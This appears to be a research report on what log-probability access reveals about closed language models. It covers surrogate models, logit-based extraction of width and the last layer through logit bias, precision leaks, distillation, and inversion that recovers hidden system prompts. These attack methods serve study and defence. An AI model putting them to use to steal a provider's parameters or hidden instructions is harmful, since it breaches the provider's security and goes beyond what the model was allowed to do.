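An auditor can estimate gradients from output probabilities, but this takes many queries, whereas white-box access gives the exact values directly.

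Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with access to text or log-probabilities can compare the answers the model gives each group, but an untested question might still reveal a difference. An auditor with access to the model's internal activations can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics, though not proof, because the information may be present in a form the classifier cannot detect.

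Context attribution is similarly limited because it can identify the sentence that led to an answer, but not how the model used it. Charnock and colleagues therefore put log-probabilities in the middle of three levels of access for official evaluators.

Auditors who have access to log-probabilities still need to examine the text a system produces. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits based on a system's outputs reflect how it behaves in practice, and that the same audit can work on any model. Log-probabilities can be misleading about how a system behaves in practice, because a model may give a harmful answer a high probability while a separate filter stops it from reaching users.

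## Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones

Most of the detailed evidence about log-probabilities comes from open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one and compute the log-probability of every token in any text. OpenAI and Google return fewer log-probabilities than they used to, but researchers who need them can study an open-weight model instead.

This argument assumes that the open-weight model is about as capable as the closed one, at least on the task being studied, that the property the researcher measures is similar in both, and that the research question isn't about one particular closed model. How much each assumption matters depends on how the researcher uses the open-weight model.

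### Test beds, samples and surrogates

A researcher who invents a method for detecting wrong answers needs models to develop it on. Almost any model will do if its probabilities are available, because the researcher claims only that the method worked on the models tested. Open-weight models are better for this than an API with top-k log-probabilities, because the researcher can hide some of the probabilities and measure how much worse the method gets.

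Researchers also generalise from open-weight models to language models as a whole. This is safest when a result holds for several developers' models and there is a reason to expect it in others. For example, post-training worsened calibration on MMLU in all six open-weight models compared, the training objective explains why, and OpenAI's charts show the same effect in GPT-4. But companies choose which models to release, so the sample isn't random, and those six models came from only three families, so their results aren't fully independent.

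Some results depend on model size. In Pasternak's study of emphasis, small models did better when their probabilities were measured than when they were asked questions, but the larger Gemma 4 models did worse. A finding that reverses among open-weight models could easily change again in a larger closed one.

The most demanding use of an open-weight model is as a surrogate that estimates the probabilities of one specific closed model. The surrogate's probabilities have to resemble the closed model's, or at least serve the same purpose.

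### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on a general capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

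The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, was six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

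Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret.

Researchers also lag by three months only if they can run the best open-weight model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Researchers can rent such a model from a hosting company, but then the company decides which log-probabilities to return. Many academic studies use far smaller models. For example, Angell and colleagues' 2026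 study of rare harmful outputs included Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024.

### Why similar scores don't mean similar probabilities

An open-weight model could get the same benchmark score as a closed one and still assign very different probabilities. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may have as few as 60 correct answers in common. Even if they choose the same option every time, one may give its choices a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.55. A benchmark that records only the chosen option would not show this difference.

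Even versions of the same model can differ in calibration. The base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 27B had almost the same accuracy on MMLU, but the assistant version was much worse calibrated. Models from different companies differ in their training data and vocabulary as well as their post-training.

Similar benchmark scores don't justify using an open-weight model's log-probabilities as a measurement of a closed model's. Equal scores are common among leading models. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, as Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). No one would use GPT-6 Astra's log-probabilities to measure Gemini's, and Kimi's are no more suitable just because anyone can compute them.

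In Liao and colleagues' audit of agents, open-weight models correctly predicted which tasks would produce larger shifts in log-probabilities for GPT-4o mini, but not for GPT-4o.

### Borrowing another model's confidence

A surrogate can be useful without matching the closed model's probabilities if it only has to identify the hard questions. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested this on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, at a time when GPT-4 returned no log-probabilities. The researchers gave each question to both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and used the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer.

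The two models' answers could differ. If GPT-4 chose Canberra and Llama 2 chose Sydney with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer would get a confidence of 0.9. The score reflects how easy the question is for Llama 2 and doesn't depend on which answer GPT-4 gave.

The researchers also combined Llama 2's probability with the confidence that GPT-4 stated when asked. The best mixture weighted the stated confidence at 0.6 and Llama 2's probability at 0.4. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55. The combined scores are 0.92 and 0.76, so the second answer now ranks lower. The table shows average AUROCs.

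| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model itself | 0.514 | 0.637 | 0.646 |
| Borrowed from Llama 2 70B | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.709 | 0.687 | 0.699 |

Borrowing confidence scores from an open-weight model helped a great deal with GPT-3.5, because its own stated confidence was almost useless. For GPT-4, borrowing made little difference on average and lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.67 to about 0.54. The paper's headline results use a different measure, the average accuracy that remains as the least confident answers are dropped. The best combination of methods raised GPT-4's score on this measure from 80.5% to 84.6%, which looks stronger than the AUROC results, but random confidence scores would already get 73.5%.

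Most of the mixture's benefit for GPT-4 came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions. Giving Llama 2's probability a weight of only 0.001, just enough to order the tied answers, raised the AUROC to 0.692.

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap in which questions are difficult for the models. Whether GPT-4 answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.39 with whether Llama 2 70B did, compared with 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B. Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that GPT-4 was right on roughly half of the questions that Llama 2 70B got wrong, and that Llama 2 70B was right on roughly a quarter of those that GPT-4 got wrong. Using Llama 2's confidence in place of GPT-4's is most likely to mislead on these questions, where only one of the models was right.

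The study could not show how much accuracy is lost by using another model's probabilities in place of GPT-4's, because GPT-4's were unavailable. The nearest comparison is Llama 2's probabilities for its own answers, which had an AUROC of 0.738. GPT-4's probabilities might have done about as well on its own answers, or less well if its mistakes were harder to detect.

### Completing a truncated distribution

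Another approach takes the log-probabilities that a closed model's API returns and estimates the ones it leaves out. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect text written by a language model. Its main detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a scoring model to compute a passage's log-probability. It then subtracts the expected log-probability for words sampled from the scoring model, and divides by the standard deviation. Machine-written text tends to score higher than human writing.

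Calculating the expected value requires the full distribution at each position. The simplest version of Glimpse fills in the missing part by assuming that each further token is less likely than the last by a constant factor λ:

p(k + j) = p(k) × λʲ

It chooses λ so that all the probabilities sum to 1. In the paper's example, the three most likely tokens after "President" are "Joe" (0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11), which leaves 0.28 for all other tokens. This makes λ about 0.72, so the estimates for the next three tokens are 0.079, 0.057 and 0.041.

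With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, estimating the probabilities of unlisted tokens instead of counting them as zero raised the average AUROC from 0.931 to 0.963. To measure the remaining error, Bao and colleagues applied Glimpse to Neo 2.7B, an open-weight model whose full distribution they could compute. The estimates got closer to the true distribution as k increased. The constant-factor version had the largest error of the three but detected machine-written text at least as well as the others, so this task doesn't need a very accurate distribution.

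Glimpse estimates the probability of the fourth-ranked token without identifying it, which is enough to calculate entropy but not to score a label that is missing from the list. The method also needs the log-probability of every token in the passage, so it cannot work with an API that returns no log-probabilities. Bao and colleagues got the passage log-probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, but OpenAI does not offer prompt scoring for its chat models.

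The same experiments also tested open-weight models as stand-ins. The table shows how well Fast-DetectGPT distinguished GPT-4's writing from human writing with different scoring models.

| Scoring model | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | Open | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 0.686 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 0.727 |
| Neo 2.7B, with GPT-J | Open | 0.900 |
| GPT-3.5, with Glimpse | Closed | 0.941 |
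| GPT-4, with Glimpse | Closed | 0.965 |

Neo, the oldest open-weight model, was the best stand-in for GPT-4, although it was used with a second model, GPT-J. Llama 3 8B was newer and larger than Neo but a much worse stand-in, so a researcher can't choose a stand-in by its benchmark scores. GPT-4 itself did better still. When it was the scoring model, a randomly chosen human text scored above a randomly chosen GPT-4 text about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for Neo.

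### Training a proxy to match a closed model

A surrogate might do better if it learned from the closed model's answers. Cui and colleagues proposed such a method, DisAAD, in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. Sample the closed model's answers to 100 prompts, and keep the ten for each prompt that agree most closely in meaning.
2. Fine-tune a small open-weight model, the proxy, to predict those answers.
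3. Train a second small model to tell the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and train the proxy to fool it.
4. To score a new answer from the closed model, run it through the proxy and compute an uncertainty score from the proxy's logits, based on the least certain tokens.

With Llama 3 3B as the proxy, DisAAD predicted which of GPT-4's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on trivia. The best of the sampling methods compared with it reached 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58. Once the proxy is trained, DisAAD also needs only one answer from GPT-4 to each question.

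The same small model had most of this performance before any training on GPT-4's answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 on TruthfulQA. Training raised the AUROC by 0.03, which is about as large as the variation that Cui and colleagues report for the trained proxy's score. Calibration got slightly worse, with the expected calibration error rising from 0.064 to 0.069.

The tests measure how well the proxy detects wrong answers, not whether its probabilities match GPT-4's. Results for two models whose real logits are available suggest that they don't match. For Llama 2 70B on TruthfulQA, the proxy had an AUROC of 0.80, while the best method using the real logits had 0.72. For Qwen3 32B on trivia questions, the proxy had 0.69 and the real logits had 0.75. A proxy that closely reproduced the logits should have done about as well as the real ones in both cases. Cui and colleagues reasonably count the first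 result as a success because they want to detect errors, but the proxy would have misled a researcher who wanted to know Llama 2's actual probabilities.

Selecting training answers for agreement also makes the proxy less likely to match the closed model's probabilities exactly. If a closed model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, keeping only the answers that agree most could remove every "Sydney". The proxy would then learn to give "Canberra" a probability near 1.

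### Where a stand-in works and where it fails

A researcher can develop a new way to estimate uncertainty from token probabilities using only open-weight models. The researcher can test it on several model families and sizes, compare it with existing scores on the same answers, and check whether it still works with only the top 20 or top 5 log-probabilities. Katz's method for rating scales, which needs the probability of every rating, for example, requires no closed model.

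A researcher who develops a method on an open-weight model can't assume that it will work equally well on GPT-6 Astra, and nobody can apply it there if it needs log-probabilities. A version that uses only text can be run on the closed model, so the researcher can test how well it works there. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they used the count-only form of semantic entropy on GPT-4.

Suppose an author wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra has memorised her novel. Neither a better open-weight model nor a larger sample would answer this, because the question is about one model and one book. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Pythia 12B almost none of it, although both had trained on the book. An estimate for GPT-6 Astra based on these models could therefore range from almost none of her novel to almost all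 of it, even if she knew that OpenAI had trained on it.

Even within a family, a larger model isn't always more likely to reproduce a given passage. Among the LLaMA 1 models compared, the 30-billion-parameter model was the most likely to reproduce one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Cooper and colleagues point out that copyright law generally judges infringement work by work, so an average over many books would not help an author in court.

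A trained proxy could even produce a false result. A proxy that started as a Llama model might give the novel a high probability because Meta had trained Llama on it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of GPT-6 Astra's answers to unrelated questions would add no information about the novel. The author could still prompt GPT-6 Astra to write out passages, but if none appeared, she would need the model's own log-probabilities to find out how likely it was to produce one.

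## What log-probabilities let an outsider extract

Log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra would help an author find out whether the model had memorised her novel, but a competitor could use them to learn about the model itself. An outsider might want the model's parameters, the full probability distribution behind its answers, its abilities, or another secret such as the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. Getting one of these does not give the outsider the others. Researchers have recovered a small part of some models' parameters almost exactly, but this gave them none of the models' abilities. They have also copied abilities from text alone, without learning any parameters.

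### Why logits reveal a model's width

Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, h, is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector x by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits z:

z = Wx

The vocabulary is much larger than h, which is usually a few thousand, so the logits can't all vary independently.

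Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The logit for "noon" is the first number in the hidden vector and the logit for "six" is the second. The logit for "dawn" is their sum, and the logit for "midnight" is twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | noon | six | dawn | midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
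| C | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

The logits for prompt C are twice those for A minus those for B. The logits for any further prompt would also be some combination of those for A and B. An outsider who saw only the last four columns could therefore work out that the hidden vector has two numbers.

The same reasoning works at any size. If an outsider places many logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WX, where the columns of X are the corresponding hidden vectors. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. It can't exceed h, because W has only h columns. The rank rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches h, and then stops rising.

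APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) show that this constant doesn't protect the provider. Subtracting the average from each vector of log-probabilities removes it, and the resulting vectors still span at most h dimensions.

Rounding errors make every new vector look slightly independent, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each extra dimension contributes. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open-weight models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and got the width right to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768. They found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

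### Recovering the last layer

The stacked logits also reveal W, up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible h × h matrix G, WX equals (WG)(G⁻¹X), so an outsider can find WG but can't tell which G applies. In the example, the outsider could learn that the score for "dawn" is always the sum of the scores for "noon" and "six", but not which two numbers the model stores internally.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

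| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, for a total of $16. Their abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that estimate is for the Instruct version. The chat version would cost about four times as much.

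Finlayson and colleagues independently studied a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated its width at about 4,096. They had measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but adjusted the figure downwards because faulty outputs can only raise the measurement and because widths are usually powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the original LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports any exact figure.

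Width is only a rough guide to a model's size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo used a similar number for each token. But its total parameter count could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, so its last layer has 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. For LLaMA 65B, with a width of 8,192, the share is 0.4%. A model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 200,000 and a width of 10,000 would have 0.2% of its parameters in its last layer.

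Nobody has shown how to extend the attack to earlier layers. The rank argument works because the model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication, whereas the earlier layers include non-linear steps. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say that a single non-linear step stops the attack, and that it probably can't be extended directly to the whole model. They see no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, though it might make other attacks easier.

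Customers might benefit from this leak more than competitors do. All of a model's logit vectors lie in the space that W defines, which differs between models, so the space works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one saved version of Pythia 70M fitted that version's space but not those of the versions saved just before and after. An auditor could use this to narrow down the cause of a change, which logprob tracking can't do. If a provider's log-probabilities change but still fit the old space, the last layer is probably the same, and the provider may have edited the hidden instructions. If they no longer fit, the last layer has changed.

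### Why logit bias matters more than log-probabilities

A list of the 20 most likely tokens is far too short for this kind of extraction. In the example with a width of 2, suppose the API showed only two of the four logits for each prompt. Any pair of values could come from some hidden vector, so the pairs would reveal no pattern. The outsider would need to see at least three logits for the same prompt. For a model with a width of 4,096, the outsider would need more than 4,096 scores for each prompt.

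Logit bias made this possible. A user who adds a large, known amount to a token's logit can push it into the visible list, then subtract the same amount to find its original score relative to another token. The user can repeat this with other tokens to fill in the rest of the vector. Carlini and colleagues say their attack worked only because some providers offered logit bias. Anthropic did not, so its models were not vulnerable to it.

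An outsider can use logit bias to work out the scores even if the API returns only text. The smallest bias that makes a token overtake the most likely one equals the gap between their scores. Finding that bias takes many more requests than reading log-probabilities, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that having log-probabilities as well makes the attack about ten times cheaper. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) used only logit bias and text to recover the last layer of a small open-weight model, including a component that even full log-probabilities don't reveal.

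A provider can prevent this attack by removing logit bias, as long as it returns only short lists of log-probabilities. If it keeps logit bias and withholds log-probabilities, the last layer can still be extracted, but at greater expense. OpenAI and Google instead restricted the use of the two features together.

### What a top-k list hides

An outsider might want the probabilities themselves more than the parameters, for example to train a copy of the model on them. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure how much a top-k list leaves unknown at a single position by calculating the largest possible disagreement between two distributions that both fit the list. The result is 0 if the list fully determines the distribution and close to 1 if it determines almost nothing about it.

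Their main result assumes that the API returns raw scores, so the user doesn't know the total for the whole vocabulary. Let M be the number of hidden tokens, τ the lowest score on the list, and Z the sum of the exponentials of the listed scores. The remaining uncertainty is

U = M exp(τ) / (Z + M exp(τ))

Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and a list gives the raw scores of three: 2 for "noon", 1 for "six" and 0 for "dawn". Z is 11.107, and the other seven tokens are hidden. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have almost no probability and "noon" has 0.665. At the other, they all have the same score as "dawn", so they share a probability of 7/18.107 = 0.387 and "noon" has 0.408. The probability that the next token is outside the list could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.387, so U is 0.387.

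Now suppose the API returns log-probabilities that correspond to probabilities of 0.632, 0.232 and 0.086. The user then knows the listed tokens' probabilities, and because these add up to 0.95, the hidden tokens' probabilities must total 0.05. The user doesn't know how that 0.05 is divided, but any two distributions that fit the list can differ by at most 0.05.

The difference is much larger with real vocabularies. With the same three raw scores and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, U would be above 0.999, because it covers the case where every hidden token is as likely as "dawn". When Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on a small Qwen3 model using the top 20 tokens, U averaged 0.908, while the probability outside the list averaged 0.176.

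The lower figure applies to OpenAI's API and others that return true log-probabilities. The higher figure would apply if an API rescaled the listed probabilities to add up to one, as Braun and colleagues warn can happen, because the user would no longer know the total probability of the unlisted tokens. A provider could therefore hide much more of the distribution by rescaling the list than by shortening it slightly, but users would also lose the true probabilities.

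The hidden share also depends on the model and the text. *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an account of how Alibaba trains its smaller models, reports that the ten most likely tokens had a combined probability of almost 1.

These limits apply to one list at one position, and other information can narrow them. Someone who knows which open-weight model a company started from might assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's score by much. In Nie and colleagues' test, assuming a rise of at most 1 would lower U from 0.908 to 0.492, but that assumption would have been wrong because their fine-tuning had changed the scores by much more.

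### Copying an ability

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs, known as distillation, can copy abilities without recovering any parameters. Nie and colleagues also tested how well this works with different kinds of access. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. This was the teacher. Each student started from the original model, and the researchers measured how much of the teacher's improvement it gained:

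share recovered = (student − original) / (teacher − original)

A student with 26.9% accuracy has recovered (26.9 − 4.0)/(44.6 − 4.0), or 56%.

| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-k probabilities on the problems | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits on the problems | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
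| Solutions and logits | 45.7% | 103% |

The top-k student scored only 1.4 percentage points higher than one that had no teacher, a difference of about seven questions on the 500-question test.

The students in the table were trained on different material as well as different kinds of output, so the table doesn't establish that text is far more useful to a copier than probabilities. Students trained on probabilities alone got them only for the text of the problems, never for the teacher's worked solutions, although working through solutions was the skill they were supposed to learn. A real customer who requests log-probabilities gets them along with the model's answer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider would also get the teacher's solutions by requesting one token's probabilities, adding a token and requesting again.

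The last two rows come closer to measuring what probabilities add. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher when the student had logits as well as solutions, but with 500 test questions this could easily be chance. That student also learned from extra Wikipedia text. Since the solutions alone recovered 96% of the teacher's improvement, the logits had little left to add.

The gap between top-k probabilities and full logits didn't appear in a second test, on short programming tasks, where top-k probabilities recovered 46% of the teacher's improvement, full logits 44% and generated text 100%. Even on mathematics, matching the teacher's probabilities more closely did not reliably transfer more ability. When the students trained on Wikipedia text, full logits removed 97% of the measured difference from the teacher's distribution but recovered only 15% of the teacher's improvement. One top-k method recovered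 28%, even though it left the student further from the teacher's distribution than the student with no teacher.

The experiment is also much easier than copying a leading model. Student and teacher had the same size, vocabulary and starting weights, and differed only by brief fine-tuning. A competitor would start from a different model and try to copy a far wider range of abilities. Nie and colleagues also tried a larger teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, but measured only how well the student matched the teacher's probabilities. In that test, top-k methods did no better than training without a teacher, while full logits helped a little.

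### What probabilities add to text

In theory, a student that learns from enough text aims at the same target as one that sees the probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives token i probability p_i and the student gives it q_i. If the teacher's text is sampled at temperature 1, the student's average loss on each token is

−Σ p_i log q_i

Training on the full probabilities would use this loss. If the prompt is "The train leaves at", the text used to train a student model continues with "noon" in about two-thirds of samples, "six" in a quarter and "dawn" in the rest. A student trained on the probabilities can learn all three proportions from one example. Probabilities should therefore help most when there is little text from the teacher, and less as more becomes available.

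*Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance* (Jia, 2025) shows a clear benefit from training a student model on a teacher's probabilities rather than on text, using a fairly small amount of text. The teacher was LLaMA 2 13B, the student had 1.1 billion parameters, and there were 15,000 training examples. On an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4, the teacher scored 63.2 and the student trained on text scored 42.7. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities scored between 47.8 and 57.6 with earlier methods and 59.7 with Jia's best method.

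Much of that range probably comes from how the students trained. The simplest method, which matches the teacher's probabilities on given text, scored 47.8. It beat text-only training on six of Jia's eight measures and did slightly worse on the other two. Several of the stronger methods are on-policy, meaning the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. This helps because a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

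A customer of a closed model would find most of these methods hard to use. The teacher has to score answers that the student wrote, which requires prompt scoring, and some of the methods also compare probabilities across the whole vocabulary. OpenAI offers neither prompt scoring nor full-vocabulary probabilities for its chat models.

Alibaba's DistilQwen2.5 models are a better guide to how much a short list of probabilities adds after extensive training on text. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models on text from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Qwen-max, then trained them to match the ten highest logits of larger Qwen2.5 models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, training on text raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 6.69 to 13.30, and training on logits raised it to 13.69. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.43 to 34.78 with text and then to 34.86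 with logits. Text therefore accounted for 94% of the total gain in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one.

The text and the logits came from different teachers, so this doesn't show how much GPT-4's own logits would have added. The order of training also matters, because the second kind has less left to improve. But a company that already has a large collection of a model's answers is in a similar position, since it would be adding logits after text.

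| Experiment | Text alone | With probabilities | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, school mathematics | 43.0 | 45.7 | 44.6 |
| Jia, simplest method | 42.7 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B student | 13.30 | 13.69 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B student | 34.78 | 34.86 | Not reported |

### On-policy training without probabilities

On-policy training turns out to be possible with text alone. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and replaced its probabilities with a second model, called a discriminator:

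1. The student and the teacher each answer the same question.
2. The discriminator learns to give the teacher's answer a higher score than the student's.
3. The student learns to write answers that the discriminator scores highly.
4. The discriminator continues to train on the student's new answers, so the student can't succeed for long by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

The researchers collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained five open-weight student models on them. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the student models' answers to everyday chat questions. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 on the same questions.

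| Student | Before training | Plain training on text | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Training with the discriminator improved on plain training for every student, and people who compared the answers usually preferred the ones it produced. Qwen2.5 14B was only 1.7 points behind GPT-5-Chat before any training, so this test barely separates the two models, and the result does not mean that Qwen became as capable. The researchers also chose the version of each student that GPT-4o rated highest, which may have inflated the scores slightly.

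The gap between student and teacher is wider on harder tests. In another of Jia's experiments, LLaMA 2 7B was trained on GPT-4's text and tested on mathematics, science and general knowledge. It averaged 49.7 with plain training and 57.6 with Jia's on-policy method, still more than 25 points below GPT-4's 83.2. GPT-4's probabilities might have narrowed the gap further, or the student might have been too small. Neither Jia nor Chi and colleagues could test this, because they didn't have the closed teachers' probabilities.

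### Hidden prompts

A company's hidden instructions affect every probability that follows. Instructions to answer in French, for example, make French words more likely. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to infer the prompt from the probabilities of a single next token.

"Language Model Inversion" used a collection of 2.3 million prompts and recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B, and 23% from its chat version. Many of the other reconstructions were close. For example, a prompt about the rules of a "sit-and-go poker tournament" was reconstructed as one about a "standard Texas hold'em poker tournament". Names were harder to recover, and a question about John Steinbeck was reconstructed as one about J.D. Salinger.

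A similar model that worked from sampled text recovered no prompts exactly. That comparison slightly understates what text can reveal, because the model saw only one answer, whereas a real user can ask many questions. Asking for the prompt can also work. The best of 20 ways of asking recovered 37% of prompts from the base version of Llama 2, more than the probabilities did, but none from the chat version.

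The method is a limited threat to current APIs because it needs nearly the whole distribution. Unlikely tokens carry much of the information about the prompt, and recovery was poor when the researchers supplied only the most likely ones. The probabilities of the top 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 would therefore reveal little. The prompts were at most 64 tokens long, and exact recovery fell to between 6% and 11% on two sets of prompts unlike most of the training data. Better methods could recover more, since Morris and colleagues did not try to find the most that could be recovered from the probabilities.

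### Numerical precision

Even 20 log-probabilities can reveal how precisely a provider's software stores its logits. Storing them in 16 bits instead of 32 saves memory but restricts them to a coarser set of values. Suppose a format allowed only multiples of 0.25, and three logits were 2, 1.25 and 0. Their log-probabilities might be −0.524, −1.274 and −2.524. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 2.524 to each gives the original logits. If adding one constant to all 20 log-probabilities puts every one of them in the coarser set, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

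Zhang, Rando and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's and Google's models in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use a 16-bit format. The researchers' blog post, *precision extraction*, reports that for each model, at least 97 of 100 prompts gave the same answer.

The 16-bit results are more reliable than the 32-bit ones. If a provider's software converts 16-bit logits to 32 bits and then rescales them before calculating the probabilities, the values no longer fit the coarser set that 16 bits can represent, and the test result is 32 bits. The test also measures only the logits, so the rest of the model could use a different precision.

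The researchers consider this a minor leak, and a provider could prevent it by adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities. Customers who track logprobs could also use the test, which might help them identify a change as a switch to lower precision.

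## Whether withholding log-probabilities prevents copying

Removing logit bias can protect a model's last layer, but it doesn't stop a competitor from training a student model on the model's answers. The case for withholding log-probabilities to prevent such copying has four premises:

1. Log-probabilities make copying much cheaper or better.
2. Copiers would use them if they could.
3. Copiers have no equally good method without them.
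4. The protection is worth more than what legitimate users lose.

Withholding log-probabilities could achieve little even if copying could cost a company a great deal. The value of withholding them depends on the marginal risk, meaning how much log-probabilities add to what a copier can do with text alone.

### How much text log-probabilities could save

One way to measure how much log-probabilities help a copier is by how much less text the copier needs to get the same result. If log-probabilities reduce the text needed to a fraction f, withholding them multiplies it by 1/f. The copier then needs 11% more text if f = 0.9, and twice as much if f = 0.5.

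Nobody seems to have measured f for a leading closed model. Nie, Jia, Wang and their colleagues compared students' scores rather than the amount of text they needed. Their results, especially those for Alibaba's small models, suggest that log-probabilities give little extra help to a copier who already has a lot of text.

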